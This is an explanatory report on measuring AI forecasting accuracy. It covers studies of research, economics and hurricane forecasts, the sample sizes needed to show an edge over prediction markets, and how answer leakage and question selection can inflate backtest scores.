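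With 45 pairs, the 95% interval for the AI's accuracy runs from about 50 to 77%. Wen and colleagues also picked the best researcher on each topic after seeing the results, and those five people got 27 right, two fewer than the AI. The AI had to choose the same method whichever one came first in the question, a requirement the researchers didn't face. Still, the panel's score is stronger evidence that a quick vote is a weak baseline than that human judgement is limited.

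At least one method in every pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended. On 35 ideas from unpublished projects, the system's accuracy was 63.6%, so it was not relying entirely on results it had read. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on a similar task and reached 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Their main test is weaker evidence of foresight because its methods came from the same years as the training examples, and the models may have read about many of the results.

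The surest way to keep an answer out of the training data is to run the experiment after the model is trained. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, then ran the changed programs (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). Before seeing the results, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 76%. Opus 5.5's predictions shared about half of their variance with the actual changes in score (R² = 0.49). However, the competitions are public and much discussed, so the models may have already known which tricks work on them.

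Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes, because an actual change of 2 units corresponded to a prediction of only about 1.2. Any forecaster with incomplete information would show this pattern, since nobody can foresee the luck that contributes to the most extreme results. Someone using the forecasts needs to know what real change to expect from a given prediction. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the real change averaged about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too large, as GPT-4's were in social science.

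### Economics experiments

The most careful recent test is in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that economists had registered before their experiments and asked how large the effects would be. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra's training data ended in April 2026, so it answered only the 862 questions from the 21 papers whose results came out from May onwards.

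Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or 0.8 points on a school test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Always predicting the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082, or 1.2 points. The gap looks small because most of the effects were small, which makes any cautious guess fairly accurate. Astra's mean squared error, which penalises big misses more, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for the average of the other papers and 0.040 for a forecast of no effect.

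Even a perfect forecast of the true effects would have some squared error, because experiments measure those effects with noise. On the questions with enough data to check, that noise accounted for nearly two-fifths of Astra's squared error.

To exclude results the models might already have seen, Vivalt used each model's training cut-off, searched for earlier talks, abstracts and press reports, and prompted the models to flag any results they recalled. They flagged none from the papers in the sample, though they did flag some from papers Vivalt had already excluded. Vivalt also removed the best-forecast papers one by one, up to about half of them, and the models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

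The models also estimated their uncertainty reasonably well. They gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the actual figure was between 75 and 83%. Their errors tended to be larger when their ranges were wider. These uncertainty estimates were much better than those in *SciPredict*, perhaps because a numerical range is easier to get right than a rating from 1 to 5, or because economics experiments are more alike than experiments across 33 branches of natural science.

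Neither Vivalt nor Bansal and colleagues compared their models with people, and most of the comparisons with specialists used models that are now old. These studies therefore don't show whether Astra forecasts better than a good economist, or by how much. It does clearly beat the simple rules that a ministry without an economist might use.

### Three answers about the common cold

None of these comparisons exist for the question of whether respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. The AI systems from FutureSearch and Preseen put the probability at 7% and 8.8%, both within the human superforecaster's range of 5 to 10%.

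The agreement among the three forecasts is some evidence against a basic mistake. The rationale from FutureSearch's system was that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that one of the main ones declined only modestly even during the COVID lockdowns, and that few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. If the system had misread the question or missed an obvious breakthrough, one of the other two forecasts would probably have been very different.

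But the second AI adds less confirmation than it seems to, because different models often make similar errors. Luo and colleagues found that models tended to struggle with the same neuroscience questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between models, while the correlation between models and people was only 0.15. The superforecaster's answer is therefore stronger confirmation, provided she hadn't seen the others. Even she could easily have arrived at a low number, since anyone who knows how often ambitious health projects miss their targets will start with one.

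The closeness of the numbers is also partly accidental. The superforecaster's answer doubled from 5% to 10% depending on how she read the wording. A reader might count all colds, for instance, or only the people who catch one in a given year. The two AI systems' answers differed by less than her two answers did.

Above all, three forecasters can agree and be wrong. If the true chance of success is 25%, the project would still fail three times out of four, and everyone who said 7% would seem to have been right. Failure is only about 1.2 times as likely with a 7% chance of success as with a 25% chance, so even a clear answer in 2040 would hardly distinguish between the two estimates.

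Scott Alexander, who ran this comparison, also asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander supports the movement working for such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters probably aren't good at this kind of question. He may be right, but he had accepted their agreement about colds much more readily, and neither system had a record of scored forecasts on either kind of question.

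## How many resolved questions does it take to prove an advantage?

A forecaster needs many resolved questions to prove an edge, because luck affects the result of any one question far more than skill does. A large edge may take fewer than 100 questions to prove, but the small edges that are realistic in busy markets can take thousands. The number needed depends mainly on the market price b, the AI's forecast p and the true chance q.

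### Luck on a single question

In the earlier example, with a market price of 60% and an AI forecast of 80%, the AI's edge is either +0.12 or −0.28. These two results are 0.40 apart, which is twice the gap between the forecasts. The same is true for any pair of forecasts. If x is the outcome (1 or 0), the edge on one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)² = (b² − p²) − 2x(b − p).

Both forecasts are fixed before the event, so only the last term depends on luck. An outcome that equals 1 with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q), where variance means the average squared distance from the mean. Multiplying the outcome by 2(b − p) multiplies its variance by the square of that number. The variance of the edge is therefore

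4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove this formula for Foresight Arena, their benchmark for scoring AI agents against Polymarket prices. If the true chance in the example is 80%, the variance is 0.0256 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.16. The expected edge is 0.04, so luck typically affects the result of one question four times as much as the AI's skill does.

If an AI copies the market price, b − p is zero and luck doesn't affect the comparison, but no number of questions will show whether the AI could forecast without the price.

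### From one question to hundreds

Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of luck. If the n questions are independent, the standard deviation of the average edge (its standard error) is the standard deviation for one question divided by √n. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the standard error.

The researcher also has to decide how often the test may go wrong. A common standard is that an AI with no edge should pass by luck only 5% of the time, and an AI with the edge in question should pass 80% of the time. Averages of many results roughly follow a bell curve, so the first condition puts the pass mark 1.645 standard errors above zero. The second requires the true edge to be another 0.842 standard errors above the pass mark. Solving for the number of questions gives

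n = 6.18 × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / edge²,

where 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.842, before rounding. The AI in the example would need about 99 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply the formula to questions with a true chance of 50% and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 points.

| True edge | Resolved questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
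| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Foresight Arena has about seven questions per round and describes 200 rounds a year as achievable. At that rate, detecting an edge of 0.01 would take about a year. The formula also helps explain why FutureEval's confidence intervals are still several points wide after about 100 shared questions.

They expect edges of about 0.01 to 0.03 against busy Polymarket markets. That looks optimistic, because even a perfect forecaster could gain that much only if prices were typically off by at least 10 to 17 percentage points.

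Their paper includes a computer simulation that illustrates how easily a test can miss a real advantage. Three simulated agents had information about the true chances that the market lacked, but after 350 questions their edges were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was significantly above zero. The simulation's leaderboard uses names such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as placeholders, so the scores are not evidence of how well those models forecast.

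### Bold forecasts

In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's variance formula, the standard error grows in proportion to the AI's disagreement with the price. This contradicts their suggestion that the error shrinks when the disagreement is strong.

| AI forecast | Expected edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0075 | 264 |
| 60% | 0.0100 | 593 |
| 65% | 0.0075 | 2,374 |
| 70% | 0 | no number is enough |

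The forecasts of 55% and 65% are equally accurate, but the 65% forecast needs nine times as many questions to prove its advantage over the crowd. The 55% forecast needs fewer questions than even the perfect forecast, because its score difference from the crowd has much less random variation and its average advantage is only somewhat smaller.

A researcher can take advantage of this by scoring the midpoint between the AI's forecast and the price. If the forecast is 60% and the price is 50%, the midpoint is 55%, and 264 questions are enough instead of 593. The researcher has to choose this method before seeing how the questions resolve. A positive result would show that the AI's forecast contains information missing from the price, but not that the AI is more accurate than the price.

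### Busy and thin markets

Now suppose the AI is exactly right, the true chance is 50% and the price is off by d. The edge is d² and the gap between the forecasts is d, so the formula simplifies to

n = 6.18/d².

Proving an advantage takes about 2,470 questions if the price is 5 points off, as it might be in a busy market, but 155 are enough if it is 20 points off, as in a thin one. At seven questions a week, the first would take almost seven years and the second about five months.

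No real AI is exactly right, and its errors matter much more in the busy market. The next table assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to errors in the market price.

| AI's typical error | Questions needed if the price is 5 points off | Questions needed if the price is 20 points off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,470 | 155 |
| 4 points | 31,000 | 174 |
| 15 points | the AI is worse than the price | 1,260 |

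An AI's slight advantage over a busy market may therefore never be provable. An advantage over a thin market can be proved much sooner, but only if the AI's errors are much smaller than those of the market price.

There may also be few thin markets on any one subject, and their prices are harder to measure. If the best offer to buy is 40 cents and the best offer to sell is 60, the midpoint is 50 cents, even if the last trade was at 42. The AI's edge can depend on which of these numbers the researcher treats as the price. Foresight Arena avoids much of this problem by choosing the markets with the most trading, but an edge is likely to be smallest there.

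Vague resolution rules increase the number of questions needed, because they cause more questions to be resolved incorrectly. Suppose the market price is 50% and both the AI's forecast and the true chance are 70%. If every question is resolved correctly, 130 questions are enough to show the AI's advantage. If 5% are resolved incorrectly, the event appears to happen 68% of the time, the AI's expected edge in Brier score falls from 0.04 to 0.032, and the test needs 210 questions.

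### Questions that resolve together

These numbers all hold only if the questions are independent, which seven markets on the same election are not. If an AI is more optimistic than the market about one party in all seven, it will win all seven or lose all seven depending on how that party does.

If the edge on one question has variance v, and the edges on two questions in the same group have correlation r, then the total edge over a group of seven has variance 7v + 42rv, because each question is paired with six others. If r is 0.2, that is 2.2 times the variance for seven independent questions. So 350 questions in groups of seven provide only as much information as 350/2.2, or about 159, independent ones. Matching 350 independent questions would take 770 grouped ones.

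For groups of m questions, the general formula for the equivalent number of independent questions is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Even a tiny correlation matters if it affects every question. A war or a financial crash, for example, could move hundreds of markets in the same season. If 1,000 questions in one season all have a correlation of 0.01 with each other, they provide about as much evidence as 91 independent questions, and adding more questions that season could never raise that number above 100. If the 1,000 questions were split evenly between two independent seasons, they would provide about as much evidence as 167 independent questions.

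When events are correlated, it also matters whether the AI's forecasts differ from the market's in the same direction. If the AI is more optimistic than the market about a party in some states and less optimistic in others, some of its wins and losses on election night will cancel out.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that markets are independent when they calculate sample sizes, but recommend allowing for correlation when several markets concern the same event. One way is to group the markets by event, calculate the average edge for each group, and use the variation between groups to estimate the error. This prevents seven markets on one election from counting as seven separate tests. It works poorly with only a few groups, because a few averages give an imprecise estimate of how much results vary by chance.

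### The winner of a crowded contest

The variance formula works for any two forecasters. MacKay uses it to compare a perfect forecaster with a rival who is always 10 percentage points off, on questions with a true chance of about 50%. The perfect forecaster has an expected edge of 0.01. After 100 questions, the standard error is also 0.01, so the rival still finishes ahead about 16% of the time. After 400 questions, that falls to about 2%.

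A contest with many entrants is much less reliable. Suppose the perfect forecaster faces 20 such rivals whose errors are unrelated. After 100 questions, it has only about a 3% chance of finishing first, because just one of the 20 needs to be lucky to beat it. After 400 questions, the chance is about 63%.

MacKay won the first of York's World Cup tournaments, in 2010, by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck. MacKay suggests as a rule of thumb that, in a contest of that size, someone who wins by more than 0.02 is almost certainly the best forecaster. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of matches, so equal confidence in a margin ten times smaller would take about 100 World Cups' worth of matches. MacKay also estimates that the top 15 to 20 players could be ranked only to within three to five places either way.

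Leaderboards of AI forecasters have the same problem. If 20 AIs with no edge each take an independent test that they have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Dominus tested 527 entries on ForecastBench. If none of that many entries had an edge, about 26 would still pass by luck.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of entrants. With 527 entrants, this raises the pass mark from 1.645 to about 3.73 standard errors. Detecting an edge of 0.02 under Foresight Arena's assumptions would then take about 1,180 questions instead of 350.

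The winner's score is also likely to overstate its edge. With 350 questions and forecasts 15 points from the price, the standard error of the measured edge is about 0.008. If 100 AIs with no edge entered such a contest independently, the luckiest would typically appear to have an edge of about 0.02.

Picking the winner on one set of questions and testing it on another usually takes fewer questions. The second test has only one entrant, so it can use the ordinary pass mark, and luck on the first set can't raise the score on the second. An AI with a true edge of 0.02 would need about 350 new questions. If its true edge were smaller than its winning score suggested, it would need more.

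### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasters get answers much faster than political forecasters. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, covering up to five days ahead. It later measures how far the storm's centre was from each predicted position. These distances also provide more information than yes-or-no answers because they show how large each error was.

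The Center's strongest AI rival is a Google DeepMind weather model, which is trained on atmospheric data and past storms and is not a language model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model's forecasts of storms' paths in 2026, through September 6, were more accurate than the Center's official ones, by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the Center's. Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) cites preliminary figures showing that DeepMind's model was still ahead on paths in mid-October.

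The Center has published more detailed results for the year before. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the average errors of both, in nautical miles, on the same forecasts.

| Days ahead | Atlantic: DeepMind | Atlantic: official | Atlantic forecasts | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
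| 1 | 26.4 | 31.1 | 170 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 157 |
| 2 | 41.4 | 49.2 | 135 | 38.7 | 41.1 | 116 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 81.4 | 103 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 87 |
| 4 | 111.7 | 113.9 | 78 | 56.7 | 77.8 | 66 |
| 5 | 173.1 | 168.5 | 59 | 87.3 | 111.9 | 49 |

DeepMind was ahead in eight of the ten comparisons, but the number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Two five-day forecasts made six hours apart share 114 of their 120 hours, so if one misses a turn in the storm's path, the other probably will too. If the 49 five-day forecasts in the eastern Pacific came from seven storms, with seven forecasts each and a correlation of 0.5 within each storm, they would provide only about as much evidence as 12 independent forecasts.

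The official errors also varied greatly from storm to storm. In the Atlantic in 2025, they were generally low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa but much larger for Imelda and Fernand. One or two difficult storms can therefore decide who leads in five-day forecasts, and even a whole season has few storms. In 2026, the Atlantic had 10 named storms, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), and the eastern Pacific had 20, according to Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026).

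Counting storms instead of forecasts removes much of this problem. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a DeepMind model predicted storm positions better than Europe's leading physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. With only ten storms, coin flips would produce at least nine wins about 1% of the time. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports a similar advantage over earlier models on storms from 2023 and 2024, with three-day forecasts as accurate as the earlier models' two-day ones. Neither study compares AI with the Center's forecasters, but both make it less likely that DeepMind's lead in 2026 was luck.

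The Center's forecasts are not independent of DeepMind's. The Center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its staff consult, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The staff therefore had access to DeepMind's forecasts but still predicted storms' paths less accurately on average than DeepMind did.

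Part of the gap may be deliberate. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials planning an evacuation need to know whether a change is real or will reverse six hours later. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind had much lower average errors than the Center, but DeepMind's predicted path jumped back and forth. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the 2026 comparisons, thought the official forecast settled on the right path sooner.

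## What can make an AI forecaster look better than it is?

The quickest way to collect hundreds of resolved questions is to use events that have already happened. This is called a backtest, and it gives scores the same day. A live test, in which the AI forecasts future events, can take months or years, and by then newer models may have replaced the one being tested. But a backtest measures forecasting only if the AI can't learn the outcomes, which can leak to it in several ways.

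In 2024 several papers reported AI forecasters that rivalled or beat people, often based on backtests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that these tests left the AI systems ways to score well without forecasting, though it doesn't prove that any of the reported scores was too high.

### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest, which scores a forecaster on questions that have already been settled, can reveal an answer just by including the question. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests an AI on a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the answer is No. Had she lived, the question would still have been open in 2025, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. An AI that knew the year of the test could therefore deduce the answer from the question's inclusion.

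The same problem can affect any set of questions chosen because they have resolved. Halawi and colleagues' backtest included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. It could not have resolved No until 2036, so the fact that it had already resolved meant the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that backtest had resolved early like this. An AI that would otherwise have answered 50% on those questions could improve its overall Brier score by almost 0.01 by noticing the pattern. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the date of the test.

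The choice of questions can also favour an AI without revealing any answers. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, tested models on old Polymarket questions, with a frozen archive of Reddit posts to search. To select the questions, they gave a language model each outcome, had it rate how well the earlier posts supported that outcome, and kept only questions with strong evidence. After they balanced the Yes and No answers, 216 of 3,427 questions remained. Searching the archive improved the scores of eight of the nine models on these questions. Some of that gain probably comes from the selection, because questions on which most posts pointed to the wrong answer were less likely to be included.

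### Search results from the future

In most backtests, the AI can search the web, and the search engine's date filter is meant to exclude pages from after the cut-off date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one result contained strong evidence from after the cut-off date, and for 41% at least one gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. A language model rated the pages, and its ratings exactly matched human ones about three-quarters of the time, so these figures are approximate.

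One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but was updated through 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. For a question about a war between the United States and Iran, it returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that included no war.

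Search rankings can reveal later events even if every page is old, because today's search engine ranks pages higher when later events have made them important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about US politics, although few people linked that date with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Deleting pages that contain later information doesn't solve this problem.

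El Lahib and colleagues measured how leaked answers affect scores by giving a model different sets of pages for 93 questions. With clean pages, the model scored 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time. With only the pages that leaked strongly, its score improved to 0.108. This test was close to a worst case, because every question had at least one page that gave away the answer and the model saw no clean pages.

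A second language model can read the search results and remove those that contain information from after the forecast date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 300 questions with and without this filter. On a 100-point scale, the models scored 13 to 16 points higher when the search had only a date limit than when the filter was added. The best and worst of the 27 set-ups in the main test were only 11 points apart, so leaked information could affect scores more than the choice of model. But the filter removed more than half of the results, including some legitimate ones, such as schedules of future events, so some of the difference in scores may come from losing useful evidence.

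*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared backtests with live forecasts. Three models forecast American share returns, market reactions and company results, all scored on scales where 1 is roughly perfect. With unrestricted search, backtest and live scores differed by 0.120 on average. Checking the dates of pages reduced the gap to 0.062, and adding a content filter reduced it to 0.029. The smaller gap is encouraging, but each score came from a single week, and one week may be easier to forecast than another.

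Careful teams can keep search leaks small. Alur and colleagues audited about 500 cases from the AIA Forecaster and found that its filter had caught leaks in 3.2% and missed them in 1.8%. The system's Brier score on ForecastBench was about 0.11, so even if every missed leak had revealed the answer, the leaks would typically have improved that score by only about 0.002.

### Knowledge from training

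An AI without search may still have been trained on reports of the outcome. Developers publish a cut-off date for each model's knowledge as a guide for users, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. One version of GPT-4o had an official cut-off of October 2023 and normally responded that it had no knowledge of a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it correctly gave the date as November 15. They concede that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

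Telling a model to ignore information from its training doesn't work well either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. Models do better on events from before their cut-offs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only about half of that difference.

The later events might have been harder to predict, so the researchers also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on events that neither model could have read about. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the leak either. About 98% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues checked did not mention later events, yet the forecasts still benefited from knowledge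 of those events.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses a simple check for memorized answers, which flags a question if three models are all correct and more than 95% confident. It flagged 27% of 568 questions. But models would also answer easy questions confidently and correctly, and the check misses cases where partial memorization moves a forecast from 40% to 70%.

### Measuring the leak

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, try to estimate how much leakage adds to a score, so that researchers can subtract it. The usual check is whether a model does better on events before its training cut-off than on events after it. To test this check, they scored five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cut-offs. None of the models could have memorized the answers, but four of the five still had a clearly larger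 edge over the crowd on the older of these questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. Such a gap can appear without leakage because a model's training data are more informative about the months just after its cut-off than about later months.

Scores alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leakage, however many questions there are. Zhang and Stadie therefore add one of two kinds of outside information. The first is a reliable cut-off date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually after that date, but memory of outcomes should stop there, so a sudden worsening of scores suggests leakage.

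The other way to estimate leakage is to compare the model with a similar "clean" model whose training data can't contain any of the answers. Suppose the tested model scores 0.10 on events before its cut-off and 0.15 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.12 and 0.14, where lower is better. The tested model does 0.05 better on the older questions, and the clean model does 0.02 better. The 0.03 difference is the estimated leakage, so the tested model's adjusted score on the older questions is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. This estimate is valid only if the clean model benefits from recent knowledge as much as the tested model does. The researchers found no significant leakage in one model when they used a better-matched clean model, but the estimate rose to 0.055 when they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

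They also work out how leakage should affect a single forecast. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the correct answer, the remaining error is 1 − w times as large. With an honest Brier score of B, the improvement is

B × w(2 − w).

A 40% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.36, where lower is better. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the right answer, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. Moving halfway therefore brings three-quarters of the possible improvement. The improvement is largest for surprising outcomes, because the original forecast scores worst on them.

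To test the method, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks of known size. They trained two copies of the same model on 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), including news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other's were the same except that the outcomes were removed. The copy trained with the outcomes gained nothing on questions without planted documents, about 0.01 on questions with one document each and 0.063 on questions with 64 each. The gain was much larger on hard questions than on easy ones, as the formula predicts.

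The cut-off method detected the planted leak but overestimated its effect. Scores changed by 0.052 at the cut-off, although the leak improved scores on the affected questions by only 0.024 on average. One reason is that most of the planted outcomes were No, so the model learned to lean towards No and did worse on later questions. Subtracting the full 0.052 would have overcorrected the score.

The adjustment removed most apparent signs of leakage in real models. Five models had done better on older questions, but none showed significant leakage when compared with a matched clean model. These tests could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The one positive result was for GPT-5.5, whose edge was 0.078 higher just before its December 2025 cut-off than just after it (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). But only 60 of those questions fell before the cut-off, and the difference was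 a non-significant 0.034 when the researchers compared GPT-5.5 with other companies' models. The method can therefore detect a large leak, but it is not yet precise enough to correct a frontier model's score to within 0.02.

### How large a false edge can be

That precision matters because real edges are small.

| Source of the difference | Difference in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Real edge that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect in busy markets | 0.01 to 0.03 |
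| Edge of Cassi's system on ForecastBench | 0.022 |
| One training document per question that states the outcome | about 0.01 |
| Sixteen such documents per question | about 0.04 |
| Training data that cover the events (DeepSeek-V3.2 against GPT-5.1) | 0.068 |
| Strongly leaking search results in place of clean ones | 0.134 |

A few leaks can make an AI look better than the market if they reveal surprising outcomes. Suppose the AI is exactly as accurate as the market, and both would give 10% to an event that then happens. If a leak raises the AI's forecast to 100%, its Brier score on that question improves by 0.81. One such leak among 40 questions creates a false average edge of about 0.02. Adding more questions reduces the effect of luck, but the false edge stays the same size if leaks affect the same share of questions. A very large backtest can therefore show a highly statistically significant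 edge even when the AI is no more accurate than the market.

### Why niche questions are exposed

A search about an election returns many pages from before the cut-off, so a later page is only one source among many. A search about whether a town council will approve a footbridge may return three pages, and one of them may report the vote. The leak is also harder to notice because there is no market price to compare the forecast with. Most people would suspect a leak if a forecaster beat a busy market by 0.10, but the same accuracy on questions without a price looks like skill.

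Researchers also often write niche questions from news articles that appeared after the supposed forecast date. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a forecaster can guess that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by their own judgement, that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific in this way. They trained a small 2021 language model on the dataset's earlier questions and gave it no news to read. It got up to 80% of the later multiple-choice questions right, where random guessing would get 25%. On questions from Metaculus, a similar model got only 55%, where random guessing would get 50%.

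Memory from training is less of a danger on obscure questions, because leakage disappears under Zhang and Stadie's formula when a model has read almost nothing about an event. The main risks are therefore search results and the way researchers write the questions. Bosse and colleagues reduced both by writing their questions and collecting their research before most of the answers existed.

A frozen archive of old pages prevents most search leaks, but it can make an AI look worse than it is. Ye and colleagues found that searching old Reddit posts improved forecasts only where people had discussed the event beforehand, and made them worse where the posts were only speculation. If the archive lacks the one useful document about the footbridge, the backtest will underrate an AI that could have found it on the live web.

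### Clean scores that still mislead

A good score may not carry over to other questions, even after every leak is removed. By one count, half of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. A system could do well on these by extrapolating from past counts and still be poor at judging whether a ceasefire will hold.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also gives little weight to rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the rest scores 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate of the rare events but does moderately well on the other questions scores about 0.10. The second forecaster wins, although someone who needs warnings of disasters would prefer the first.

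A reckless forecaster can also win by betting on one event that affects many others. Suppose an election is a toss-up, and each of 100 later events has a two-thirds chance if one candidate wins and a one-third chance if the other does. An honest forecaster gives each event 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and gives each event two-thirds. The gambler can expect to score 0.22 if that candidate wins and 0.33 if not, which is worse than the honest forecaster on average but better in half of such tests. On a crowded leaderboard, one of the gamblers will probably be near the top. Testing forecasters over several separate periods exposes the gamblers, because they have to guess right each time.

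### What a sound live test requires

Backtests are still useful for choosing between versions of a system, since anyone can repeat them in a day. To prove an advantage, a developer needs a live test with rules that prevent leakage and selective reporting.

The AI must submit its forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, and people can know the outcome before the official resolution date. In Ma and colleagues' backtest, the models could use pages up to a cutoff day, and a report of a race in Monaco was already available on that day. A live test would have the same fault if its deadline were just before official resolution.

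A public, time-stamped post proves when someone made a forecast, but it also lets competitors copy it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Foresight Arena prevents copying with a method called commit and reveal. Before the deadline, each AI combines its forecasts with a long secret number, runs them through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and publishes only the code. The secret number stops rivals from hashing likely forecasts until they find a match. After the deadline, the AI reveals its forecasts and the secret number, so anyone can rerun the function and check that the codes match. Changing even one forecast would produce a different code.

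This proves that the forecasts are old, but not that they are a fair sample. Someone other than the developer should choose the questions, because a developer could pick subjects that suit the AI. The developer must also report every forecast from every version entered. Otherwise, the developer could enter 20 versions under different names and advertise the best, or withhold forecasts that had started to look bad. The rules therefore need to penalize developers for forecasts they never reveal.

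A third party should settle the questions by rules fixed in advance. Foresight Arena uses the outcomes recorded for Polymarket's markets, which neither the organisers nor the entrants control. But Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

Finally, the test must record the market price at the same moment as the forecast, as Foresight Arena does. Dominus found that prices on ForecastBench became more accurate in the ten days before forecasts were due. Anyone who copied the newer prices would have appeared to have an edge over a baseline of the older ones.

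## Does accuracy on short-term questions carry over to harder ones?

Nearly all the scores that put AI forecasters level with the best people come from questions that resolved within weeks or months. People also want forecasts about events decades away and about the effects of their own choices. Short-term accuracy is some evidence of skill on these harder questions, but it carries over unevenly. Human specialists kept an advantage for 25 years on one political subject and had none on another. AI models that forecast well a few weeks ahead can do badly over longer periods.

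### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

The best evidence from human forecasters comes from a side project of Philip Tetlock's. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast border changes and secessions. The last deadlines passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

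The groups were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons. In 1997, 11 specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who believed the chance was 3% had to answer zero. About 65% of all answers were zero.

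| Average Brier score over the three deadlines | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists' score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. That is still better than the roughly 0.10 they would have scored by giving every country a 12% chance, which is about the share of nuclear questions that resolved Yes within 25 years and which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists weren't simply raising false alarms, either. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On questions about borders, specialist knowledge didn't help, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear questions.

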